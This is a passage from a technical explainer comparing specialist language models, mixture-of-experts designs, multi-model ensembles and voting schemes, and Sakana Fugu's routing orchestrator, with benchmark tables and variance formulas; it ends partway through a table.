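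The same compute can train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on only about 350 billion tokens. Under the law, 220 billion of them, or 63%, went to the shared phase, which left about 8 billion for each specialist. Larger models benefit from splitting later, probably because they have the capacity for more domains. With a larger budget, the best number of shared tokens rises, but their share of the total falls.

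An approximate split between shared and specialist training is good enough, since the loss changes little near the best split. Skipping the shared phase is a much bigger mistake. At 1.3 billion parameters, specialists trained from scratch did much worse than a general model. However, a 125-million-parameter model trained on far more text for its size did better without a shared phase.

### What the specialists gained

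Seto and colleagues compared five systems with the same training compute. The last column averages their scores on eight question-answering tests.

| System | Training tokens | Parameters used per token | Parameters stored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General 1.3B | 720B | 1.3B | 1.3B | 62.3% |
| 16 specialists, 1.3B each | 340B shared, 24B each | 1.3B | 20.8B | 64.3% |
| General 2.7B | about 350B | 2.7B | 2.7B | 64.2% |
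| 16 specialists, 2.7B each | 220B shared, 8B each | 2.7B | 43.2B | 65.6% |
| General 6.7B | 140B | 6.7B | 6.7B | 65.1% |

The reported gain of up to 2% is the specialists' advantage over a general model of the same size, about 2.1 percentage points at 1.3 billion parameters and 1.5 at 2.7 billion. In the comparison with a model that does about twice as many calculations per token at inference, the 1.3-billion-parameter specialists score almost the same as the 2.7-billion-parameter general model.

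The larger specialists also beat the 6.7-billion-parameter model by 0.6 points. The lead falls to 0.2 points without BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which the 6.7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter general model.

Specialists were more clearly useful for predicting specialised text. The measure was *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. On five collections of specialised text, the 1.3-billion-parameter specialists lowered perplexity by an average of 9%, with reductions ranging from 4% for mathematics problems to 16% for court opinions.

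These comparisons match training compute but not memory. Together, the 16 smaller specialists store almost eight times as many parameters as the general model whose score they match. Repeated text may also have slightly handicapped the small general model, because its 720 billion training tokens came from a collection of about 400 billion, though Seto and colleagues doubt that this hurt it. They did not test a mixture-of-experts model with the same 20.8 billion stored parameters.

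### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward step in most of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts. A *gate* in each of these layers scores every expert for the current token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. Developers train the gates and experts together on all the data.

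The experts usually have the same size and shape and differ only in the functions they learn. Nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry, and they do not necessarily divide the work that way. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) note in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that researchers have not yet clearly observed specialisation, even in leading models.

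Li and colleagues also compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models that had the same total parameters and training compute. This comparison is stricter than most, in which the mixture-of-experts model has more total parameters than the dense one. At about 2 billion parameters, the best design used roughly 20% of its parameters per token, and designs that used between about 15% and 48% beat the dense model. The best design's improvement over the dense model was a little over half of what a dense model gained from 1.8 times the compute.

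However, the mixture-of-experts model used less compute per token, so it was trained on 4.6 times as much text with the same total compute. Li and colleagues then limited both kinds of model to the same text, training the mixture-of-experts model on it for several passes. It still had the lower loss with parameters, compute and text all equal.

A 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on fresh text beat a dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute on 12 of 16 listed tests. When it was trained repeatedly on a smaller collection instead, it won on only 4. Its MMLU score fell from 33% to 25%, which is what guessing would achieve on a test with four options per question. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also found that mixture-of-experts models need plenty of training. Those with 20 million active parameters lost to dense models after 400 million tokens but beat them after 2 billion.

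### What the unused experts cost

A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation but not memory use, because any token may need any expert. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that stores 30 billion and uses about 3 billion per token. At two bytes per parameter, the mixture-of-experts model takes up 60 gigabytes, compared with 28 for the dense model, but does roughly a fifth of the calculations. It is also less stable in training, because the gate can collapse to using only a few experts.

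Batching can also remove much of the saving in memory reads during decode. Suppose each token uses 8 of 128 experts, all equally popular. For one user, the chip reads one sixteenth of the experts for each token. With 64 users in a batch, it reads about 98% of them, because it must read every expert that at least one token uses.

Large models spread their experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel to the right chip and back in every expert layer. If the gate favours some experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, but this doesn't remove the overhead. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* that training models with 32 experts took a median of 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as training dense models with the same nominal compute. They had not optimised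 their software for speed, so a company with better software would probably have less overhead.

When memory is limited, adding experts also means making the rest of the model shallower or narrower, which slightly reduces the model's quality. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, therefore recommend storing as many parameters as memory allows but dividing them among relatively few experts.

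### How the best number of experts depends on the data

Dag and colleagues tested whether more varied training data favours more experts. They trained 64 models, varying the size, the number of experts (1, 4, 16 or 32) and the number of languages (1, 12, 50 or 200). A model that learns more languages tends to get worse at the ones it already had, because the languages compete for the same parameters.

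Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by 0.080 for dense models but by only 0.014 for models with 32 experts, an increase 83% smaller. Both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of text in each of those 12 languages. When the comparison was repeated at one model size with different random starting points, the increase was 66% to 84% smaller. But the models were matched on parameters used per token, not on total parameters. At the size used for the repeats, the model with 32 experts stores 2.2 billion parameters and the dense one 0.19 billion.

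The study also compared two designs that needed nearly equal memory, each storing about 380 million parameters. One had 16 experts and used 93 million parameters per token, while the other had 4 experts and used 190 million. At a training budget of 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations, the design with 4 experts had the lower loss on 12 languages when the models were trained only on those. When the models were trained on 200 languages, the design with 16 experts did better on the same 12.

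With more compute, the 4-expert design eventually pulled ahead in both cases, but with 200 languages it needed 1.6 times as much compute to do so. These budgets count only nominal calculations. Models with 16 experts also ran less efficiently than those with 4, so the 4-expert design would pull ahead earlier if the budget were measured in GPU-hours. With more memory available, 32 experts, the most tested, worked best throughout the range the models shared.

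More varied data therefore made experts more valuable, but not because each expert specialised in a few languages. Dag and colleagues found no consistent link between how strongly the gate separated languages and how much the experts helped. The extra capacity seems to matter even when the gate divides the data among experts in a way that a person would not recognise.

### Specialists from separate owners

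Split training belongs to a line of work that began in 2022 with Branch-Train-Merge, which trained copies of one model on different domains and combined them by averaging either their parameters or their predictions. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) instead turned the copies into experts inside one model, then trained that model further so that a gate could learn to choose among them. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar method to the later stages of training. Seto and colleagues point out that earlier projects took the shared model as given or spent more than half of the training on it, without examining when to split.

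Branch-Train-MiX needs all the domains' data in one place for its final phase, which is impossible if, for example, a hospital can't share its records. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets each data owner train an expert privately and contribute only the result. It starts with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each owner pairs a frozen copy of that model's feed-forward layers with a trainable one, so the new expert learns to work alongside the public one. The owner also trains the new expert's row of the gate. The developers can then join all the rows without further training, and can remove an owner's expert later.

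In a test with public text and three specialist collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8%. A mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on the same collections averaged 46.3% with the same compute, which covered half of the text, and 51.5% with twice the compute, which covered all of it. The full FlexOlmo has eight experts and uses four at a time, or 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters, so it needs much more compute to run than the 7-billion-parameter model it started from.

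A smaller version of FlexOlmo is easier to compare with a dense model. Shi and colleagues built it by adding two experts, for mathematics and code, to the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It averaged 52.8%, against 49.8% for the released OLMo 2, which had the same training compute. The FlexOlmo version needed 2.5 times as much computation for each answer, so part of its lead may come from using more parameters.

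### A question sent to the wrong specialist

The individual specialists in Shi and colleagues' test show what a routing mistake can cost:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, before specialising | 8.1% | 1.0% | 57.0% |
| Mathematics specialist | 50.4% | 18.1% | 51.1% |
| Code specialist | 6.0% | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| One model trained on everything | 49.4% | 22.2% | 57.8% |

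The code specialist answers 6% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 50% for the mathematics specialist. Sending a code question to the mathematics specialist reduces accuracy much less, because that model is also fairly good at code.

Specialists are worth using only if the router is accurate enough. If the right specialist scores g points above a general model and the wrong one scores l points below it, the router must be right more than l / (g + l) of the time. Compared with the public model, the mathematics specialist gains 42.3 points and the code specialist loses 2.1, so the router needs to be right only about 5% of the time. This threshold is low because the public model had little mathematics in its training text. The fairer baseline is the jointly trained model in the last row, which used the same training compute as FlexOlmo. Against that model, the right specialist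 gains 1 point and the wrong one loses 43.4, so the router has to be right about 98% of the time. The 98% figure is uncertain because, with 100 questions per task, a 1-point gain could easily be chance.

Shi and colleagues also tried two language models as routers for the same set of specialists. The system scored 41.5% on mathematics with one router and 21.5% with the other. With either router, its average score over all the tests was lower than that of the mathematics specialist alone.

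Sending a question to the wrong specialist does less harm after a longer shared phase, because the specialists have more in common. Seto and colleagues tested this indirectly by keeping only two of their 16 specialists, so that many questions went to a model for another domain. This lowered the average score by 3.1 points when the shared phase took 10 billion tokens of a 150 billion token budget, and by 1.9 points when it took 120 billion.

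FlexOlmo's gate also falls back on the public expert unless a specialist's score beats the public expert's by a set margin. Without this margin, the average score fell by about a point.

### A question that spans two domains

Some questions belong to no single specialist. A dispute over a drug patent, for instance, may need both law and chemistry. Split training sends the whole question to one model, which has only its shared training to rely on for the other subject. Suppose a specialist gets 90% of steps right in its own domain and 60% in another, while a general model gets 75% right in both. On a question with one step from each domain, the specialist succeeds 54% of the time and the general model 56%, if errors are independent. The specialist's 15-point lead on single-domain questions has disappeared. (These figures are invented.)

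A mixture-of-experts model can handle such questions more easily because its gates choose experts again for every token in every layer. In FlexOlmo, different combinations of experts were active at different layers, and the MMLU score rose with the number of experts active at once, up to four. With all eight experts, FlexOlmo scored 45% on a collection of college admission tests, while none of its separate specialists exceeded 42%. This suggests that combining specialists helps, but it doesn't directly test whether the model can combine knowledge from two domains in one answer, because the gates may only have found the right expert for each question.

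### What the system has to know about a query

Before it starts answering, a split system must determine which domain the query belongs to, whether one specialist covers all of it, and whether that specialist beats a general model there. The domain is often easy to identify. Seto and colleagues found that the first eight tokens of a document were enough to identify that document 48% of the time, the first 32 tokens 88% and the first 128 tokens 99.7%. Choosing one of 16 clusters should be easier than identifying a single document. But a short question may give few clues, and a conversation can change subject after the router has chosen a specialist. A new specialist can't reuse the old one's KV cache, because their parameters differ, so it has to process the whole conversation again.

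Specialists are therefore most practical when the owner knows the domain in advance, as with a tool for lawyers or a program inside a code editor. The owner can also save memory by loading only the relevant models. When Seto and colleagues kept the seven specialists that best matched their tests and used only two for each test, the average score fell from 61.5% to 61.0%. With the same two specialists for all the tests, it was 59.6%.

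## Combining answers from different models, or many answers from the best one

A system that can't tell in advance which model suits a question can ask several models and combine their answers, or take the uniform approach and ask the best model several times. Two studies seem to disagree about which works better. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated answers from the best model usually beat answers from a mixture of models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Much of the disagreement comes from the different baselines the two studies used.

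### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

In Mixture-of-Agents, a popular method from 2024, several models (the *proposers*) answer the same question, and another model (the *aggregator*) reads all their answers and writes the final reply. In a longer version, the proposers read one another's answers and write new ones before the aggregator writes the final reply. With six proposers, the basic version needs 7 model runs and the longer one needs 13.

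Li and colleagues, at Princeton, kept the basic procedure but took all six answers from the strongest proposer, a version they call Self-MoA. One model can give six different answers because the program chooses each token partly at random. The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

The first test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from GPT-4. The score is the system's win rate, corrected for reply length. The proposers were six open models, and Qwen1.5-110B was the aggregator.

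| System | Win rate | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best proposer | 53.1% | 1 |
| The other five proposers | 25.4–43.9% | 1 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, basic | 59.1% | 7 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, longer version | 65.4% | 13 |
| Self-MoA with WizardLM | 65.7% | 7 |

With seven runs each, Self-MoA led by 6.6 percentage points, probably because its aggregator received better answers. The six models' own win rates average 37.3%, well below WizardLM's 53.1%. How the answers were combined mattered less. When Li and colleagues had the aggregator return the most consistent answer instead of combining them all, both systems did worse, but the gap was almost the same (60.2% for Self-MoA against 53.8%).

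Self-MoA used two models in this test, with WizardLM writing the proposals and Qwen combining them. Li and colleagues also tested two small Gemma 2 models near the top of the leaderboard, each of which wrote and combined its own answers. Combining four answers raised one model's score from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%.

A similar test with a single proposer in the 2024 paper gave a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that the test used a weaker proposer.

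### When each model has a speciality

The uniform system had an advantage on AlpacaEval because one proposer was clearly the best. Li and colleagues then chose three models that were each best on a different one of three tests, MMLU, CRUX (predicting the inputs and outputs of short Python functions) and MATH (competition problems). They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, all with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator.

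| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, one answer | 66.2% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, one answer | 60.9% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, one answer | 54.4% | 27.9% | 69.6% | 50.6% |
| Best mixture (three answers from the maths model, three from the code model) | 65.8% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| Self-MoA, code model throughout | 65.2% | 50.8% | 63.1% | 59.7% |
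| Self-MoA, best model for each test | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% | 63.8% |

The comparison behind the reported 3.8-point lead (63.8% versus 60.0%) favours Self-MoA in two ways. Self-MoA could use a different model for each test, while the mixture stayed the same. Self-MoA also used the best model for each test as its aggregator. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, its average is 62.7%, and the lead falls to 2.7 points. If the mixture can also change between tests, the best of the 13 mixtures for each test averages 61.2%, and the lead falls to 1.6 points.

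Mixing models won narrowly when the system did not know which test a question came from. In that case, the code model was the best single model overall, and combining six of its answers gave an average score of 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures beat this, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Leads this small could be due to chance, especially since they are the best two results out of 13.

Extra answers did not always help much, even from the best model. On MATH, the maths model scored 69.6% with one answer and 69.8% with several of its answers combined.

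### Quality against diversity

To separate the effects of quality and variety, Li and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with different mixtures and different amounts of randomness. They then fitted a straight-line formula for each test:

score = a × quality + b × diversity + c

Quality is the average accuracy of the six proposers. Diversity is the *Vendi score*, which estimates the number of distinct answers among the six. It is 1 if all six are identical and 6 if they have nothing in common. Both are in standard deviations, so a and b are how many points the score rises when quality or diversity, respectively, rises by one standard deviation.

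| Test | Quality (a) | Diversity (b) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Quality and diversity both helped on every test, but quality helped more. This depends partly on the choice of models. On CRUX, the models' accuracy ranged from 28% to 50%, so one standard deviation of quality was a large difference. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, diversity would explain more of the result.

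The fit on MMLU improved to about 90% when the quality measure gave more weight to the proposers closest to the best one. This suggests that the aggregator can partly ignore weak answers.

### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang and colleagues used three open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. An agent here is a model with a set of instructions. Some agents also had a *persona*, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The results for voting were as follows:

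| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy with that number | Best accuracy with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Model and persona | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

The claim about two agents comes from the last row, which combines different models with different personas. Mixing models without varying the personas took four agents. The team that varied only the personas is still a uniform system.

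The baseline averages the results of three uniform teams, one for each model. Someone choosing a uniform system would use the best of the three, as Li and colleagues did. A mixed team of two also includes only two of the models, so it can leave out the weakest, which the baseline always includes.

The comparison of two agents with sixteen also uses unequal budgets, since the mixed team made an eighth of the calls. This difference favours the mixed team, although much of the saving is available without mixing. Yang and colleagues found that uniform teams stop improving at about four agents. On Formal Logic, one of the seven tests, two Llama agents without personas scored 45.2% and sixteen scored 42.9%.

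Other comparisons in the study do match the number of calls. The widest covers all seven tests but varies only the personas. With 16 agents, personas raised average accuracy by 7.5 points in voting and 5.4 in debate. Both sides used all three models, so these gains are evidence that varied instructions help, but they don't show whether varied models do.

Yang and colleagues report each model separately for Formal Logic, which allows a comparison with the best one. The table shows accuracy by vote.

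| Agents | Best single model | Mixed models | Best single model, with personas | Mixed models, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 8 | 43.7% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 44.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% | 57.9% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 50.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Without personas, the mixture scored the same as the best model when teams had two agents, and 4 to 6 points higher when they had more. With personas, it scored between 1.6 points lower and 4 points higher. The test has only 126 questions, so a 4-point lead is five questions. The comparison favours the baseline, because the best model was picked separately for each team size after the results were known.

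The mixture's lead was much larger in debate. With eight agents and personas, it scored 53.2%, 14.3 points more than the best single model. But debating made the uniform Qwen and Llama teams much worse, while the Mistral team hardly changed. Eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% in a simple vote and 35.7% after debating. Their vote took 8 calls and came within a point of the mixed debate, which took 32. The mixture's advantage may therefore come from limiting how errors spread between agents.

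Yang and colleagues did not establish that the result holds for stronger models. They tried personas on two small commercial models, but did not mix models in that test. The score of one, GPT-5-mini, rose from 0–6% to 35–55%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format more than bad reasoning.

Neither study matched the computing resources actually used. Li and colleagues counted a run of a 72-billion-parameter model the same as a run of a 110-billion-parameter model. A call late in a debate takes more compute than an independent answer, because the agent also has to process the other agents' responses. Several answers from one model can also share a single prefill of the prompt, while each different model has to process the prompt separately and needs its own memory.

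### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain their result using K, the number of *effective channels*, which are sources in a team that provide different information. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel, even though they take two calls.

The accompanying theory starts with the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains after reading the question. It treats this uncertainty as a set of independent missing facts, which together determine the answer. The *complementarity rate*, written α, is the chance that a new channel reveals any particular missing fact. One channel leaves a fact hidden with probability 1 − α, so K independent channels all leave it hidden with probability (1 − α)^K. On average, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is therefore

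remaining share ≤ (1 − α)^K ≤ exp(−αK)

If α is 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% of the uncertainty and five leave at most 17%. Each new channel helps less than the one before. Sixteen agents that amount to two channels gain no more than two agents that do.

In this model, a channel can fail to reveal a fact but never gives false information, so adding an agent never does harm. Real agents, however, also give wrong answers, which count in a vote. The bound applies to the information in everything the agents wrote, but an aggregator may be unable to extract that information.

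K is also hard to measure, since it depends on the correct answers. Yang and colleagues estimate it with K*, which measures how varied the agents' texts are. The calculation is similar to the Vendi score. On ARC, a set of science questions, voting gave these results:

| What differs between agents | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Persona | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Model | 1.25 | 83.8% |
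| Model and persona | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Varying only the agents' personas raised K* more than using different models did, but it hardly changed accuracy, so K* seems to reflect differences in wording as well as in information. Across all the experiments, the number of agents and the type of team explained 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* raised this to 21%, and counting only the variety among correct answers raised it to 39%. Part of that last increase may be circular, because a more accurate team has more correct answers and so more room for variety among them.

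### What error correlation does to an average

A simpler calculation shows how two estimates can be as good as sixteen. Suppose N models estimate the same number. Each is right on average, with error variance σ² (its average squared error), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. Averaging them adds up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) pairwise terms of ρσ², then divides by N². The variance of the average is

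σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Averaging two estimates with correlation ρ = 0.2 gives a variance of (0.2 + 0.8/2)σ² = 0.60σ². Averaging sixteen with ρ = 0.6 gives (0.6 + 0.4/16)σ² = 0.625σ², which is slightly worse. Even an unlimited number of estimates at ρ = 0.6 could only match the first result, because adding estimates shrinks only the second term.

This assumes that the two different models are equally good. Suppose instead that the partner's error variance is r times that of the better model. The plain average of the two then has variance

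σ² × (1 + r + 2ρ√r) / 4

With ρ = 0.2 between the two models, and 0.6 between repeated estimates from the better one, a weaker partner soon cancels the gain:

| Partner's error variance | Variance of the pair's average | Uniform alternative with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00σ² | 0.60σ² | Unlimited estimates from the better model |
| 1.08σ² | 0.625σ² | Sixteen estimates from the better model |
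| 1.68σ² | 0.80σ² | Two estimates from the better model |
| 2.38σ² | 1.00σ² | One estimate from the better model |

Averaging one answer from the better model with one from a partner model loses its advantage over averaging sixteen answers from the better model once the partner's variance is just 8% higher. Compared with two answers from the better model, the pair keeps its advantage until the partner's variance is 68% higher. If the partner's variance is more than 2.38 times the better model's, the pair's average is worse than a single answer from the better model.

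If we know which model is better, giving it more weight can reduce the damage from a weaker partner. When the partner's variance is 2.38σ², weighting the better model at 75% and the partner at 25% lowers the combined variance from 1.00σ² to 0.83σ². Combining two estimates from the better model would still give a slightly lower variance, 0.80σ².

### Votes that take reliability into account

The same problem affects votes between language models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined answers from nine small models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions. A simple majority vote got 63.0% right, while the best model alone got 75.0%. At least one of the nine was right on 94.3% of the questions, so correct answers were often outvoted.

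Much of the loss came from reducing each model's output to a single choice. When Rozza and colleagues sampled eight answers from each model and pooled their frequencies, accuracy rose to 71.4%. They then weighted the models by reliability, which they estimated from how often the models agreed, without checking any answers against the correct ones. This raised accuracy to 76.9%, compared with 75.3% for the best model when it also sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem.

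In a weighted vote, a model that is right with probability π gets a weight of log(π × m / (1 − π)), where m is the number of possible wrong answers. With four possible answers, so that m is 3, a model that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.5, one that is right half the time gets 1.1, and one that guesses gets zero. Two 50% models that agree would outvote the 80% model in a simple vote, but not in this one, because their combined weight is only 2.2.

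The combined system beat the best overall model's single answers by 2 points, and about 1.5 of those came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K made up 120 of the 1,560 questions, and the combined system scored 20 points higher on it than the best overall model. The strongest model on GSM8K was one of the weakest overall, so a model with a poor average score can still be useful in a combination. The combined system ran 22.2 billion parameters per question, more than seven times the size of the largest single model.

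Weighting models by their overall reliability gives each model the same weight on every question. A system can instead learn which model to ask for each task, as Sakana Fugu does.

### How correlated real models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with four options per question, the average was 60%, while random wrong choices would agree a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

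Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. This makes mixing less useful, because the models closest in quality to a strong model are also likely to share its errors. An aggregator may share them too. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge another, the judge marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake.

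These agreement rates are not values of ρ, so they can't go into the variance formula. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring ρ in a test where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But the researchers measured errors against human ratings, so any mistake by the human rater would appear in every model's error and raise the correlation.

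Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, estimated correlations among newer models, including GPT-5-chat, on yes-or-no questions. On medical questions, correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On MMLU, they were about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between families. On film reviews, where almost every model was accurate, the average correlation was 0.90.

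These figures describe a hidden difficulty score, not the right and wrong marks themselves. In this statistical model, each question has a difficulty common to all models, and each model adds its own random variation. More models average out the variation but not the common difficulty. If every model has error rate ε and every pair has correlation ρ, even the best possible way of combining unlimited models leaves an error rate of

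Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are each right 80% of the time, the lowest possible error is 17% at ρ = 0.8, 14% at 0.6 and 9% at 0.4. Moving from one family to several can lower this limit, while adding more models from the same family cannot.

The practical gain was small. Turkmen and colleagues built teams by adding whichever model provided the most new information about the correct answer. On the medical questions, their best team of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models together and about the same for GPT-5-chat alone. Another method, which penalised overlap between models' answers more heavily, added models with only 66% to 67% accuracy, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

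Current models can also differ widely in accuracy, yet a simple vote would count them equally. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best, got 90.5% right, and the weakest got 57.7%.

The value of diversity also depends heavily on whether the system can recognise a correct answer. In programming, a test suite may be able to do this. One correct program is then enough, and a weak model can't outvote a strong one. Without such a check, wrong answers count against right ones.

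### When to add a different model

The two experiments used very different sets of models. On AlpacaEval, Li and colleagues' proposers had win rates from 25% to 53%, so replacing WizardLM's answers with the others' greatly lowered the average quality of the answers. On Formal Logic, Yang and colleagues' three models scored between 42.1% and 44.4% with 16 votes each and no personas, so mixing them lowered the average quality only slightly, and the mixed team scored 50.0%.

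The baselines widened the difference. The AlpacaEval mixture's 59.1% would have looked like a large gain from diversity if compared with the six proposers' average of 37.3%. On Formal Logic, the mixed teams had a modest lead or none over the best of the three models.

Li and colleagues also tested two models of nearly equal quality, Qwen2-7B (66.2% on MMLU) and Llama-3.1-8B (66.4%). With Qwen as the aggregator, three answers from each gave 70.7%, which was better than six answers from Qwen (69.0%) but slightly worse than six from Llama (71.3%). Llama was the more useful proposer here, even though the two models were about equally accurate with one answer.

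Their most direct test of adding a second model began with 30 answers from Qwen2-7B, which they combined in small groups. Adding answers from Llama then raised accuracy by about 2%. Adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5% less accurate than Qwen on this test, lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%. Further answers from Qwen added little by that stage, which favoured adding a new model, but the new model still helped only if it was good enough.

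The variance formula gives the same rule for two calls and a plain average. Let ρ_s be the correlation between two answers from the better model, and ρ_d the correlation between the two different models. Asking the other model is better than asking the same one again if

r + 2ρ_d√r < 1 + 2ρ_s

where r is again the partner's error variance divided by the better model's. With correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, r can be as high as 1.68. For a rough idea of current models, take 0.8 for ρ_s and 0.65 for ρ_d, in line with Turkmen and colleagues' estimates for MMLU within and between families. The partner can then have only about 18% more error variance.

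A different model is therefore worth adding when it is nearly as accurate as the best one on the questions being asked and tends to get different questions wrong. If it is clearly weaker and the system can't tell which answers to trust, it is better to get another answer from the best model.

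## Sakana Fugu, a model trained to delegate to other companies' models

A system can learn which model is good at what and assign work accordingly, instead of asking several models and combining their answers. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI sells one such system, Sakana Fugu. Its *workers*, the models that do the assigned work, include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sakana trained only the *orchestrator*, the model that assigns the work.

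Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the model. Fugu, meant for everyday use, sends each turn of a conversation to one worker model. Fugu-Ultra, which is slower and meant for hard problems, writes a plan that can involve several workers. The uniform alternative to either is to use the best single worker for everything, calling it once or several times.

### How Fugu chooses a worker

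Fugu is built on an ordinary pre-trained language model. Such a model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, and normally uses them to calculate the next token. Fugu instead passes one hidden state from the final layer to a small added network, the selection head, which scores each worker. The scores determine which worker gets the request. Fugu doesn't write any text, so it skips the slow decode phase and adds little delay.

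The design comes from Trinity, an earlier Sakana system that chose a model and assigned it a role as thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu drops the roles to save time. It chooses a model again at every turn, so one model can begin a task and another can take over.

Training changes only the selection head and a small part of the underlying model. Sakana's engineers split large tables of parameters into two fixed parts and a list of scale factors, and trained only the scale factors. For an illustrative table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, that means adjusting 4,096 values instead of 16.8 million.

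In the first stage of training, the engineers collected questions with known answers and ran every worker on each question several times. They then turned each worker's average success, r, into a target probability:

p(worker j) = exp(r_j / τ) / the sum of exp(r / τ) over all workers

The smaller the constant τ, the more strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers succeed 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. With τ = 0.1, their target probabilities are 73%, 27% and 0.07%. With τ = 1, they are 42%, 38% and 21%. Training moves Fugu's own probabilities towards these targets. If the label named only the best worker, the second and third would both have a target of 0%, although the second is nearly as good as the first.

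Single questions don't show how well a worker edits files or reacts to error messages over many turns. For the second stage, the team therefore built whole tasks from real sessions with programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A task earns 1 if the system completes it and 0 if not, which gives no hint about which turn's choice was wrong. The team used an evolutionary search, which needs only the final result:

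1. Make many copies of the current parameters, each with small random changes.
2. Run each copy on whole tasks several times and average its results.
3. Combine the best copies, giving more weight to those that did better, and start again from the result.

The method, sep-CMA-ES, also tracks how large the random changes to each parameter should be. The search is practical here because there are few parameters to adjust and each decision takes little compute. Sakana AI found it much more stable than applying the first stage's method to whole tasks.

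In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Fugu had to merge two versions of a program. It gave the early turns to GPT-5.5, which fetched both versions and began the merge. When the merge hit a conflict, Fugu switched to Opus 4.8. Neither version contained the rule the program needed, so Opus worked it out from the examples.

### How Fugu-Ultra writes a plan

Fugu-Ultra extends another earlier Sakana system, the Conductor, which writes its instructions in ordinary language. A plan has up to five steps, and each step specifies a subtask, a worker and an *access list* of the earlier steps whose results the worker may see. The last step's output is the answer.

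One question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, asked for the outcome of a position in the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. In outline, Fugu-Ultra's plan was:

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier results it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
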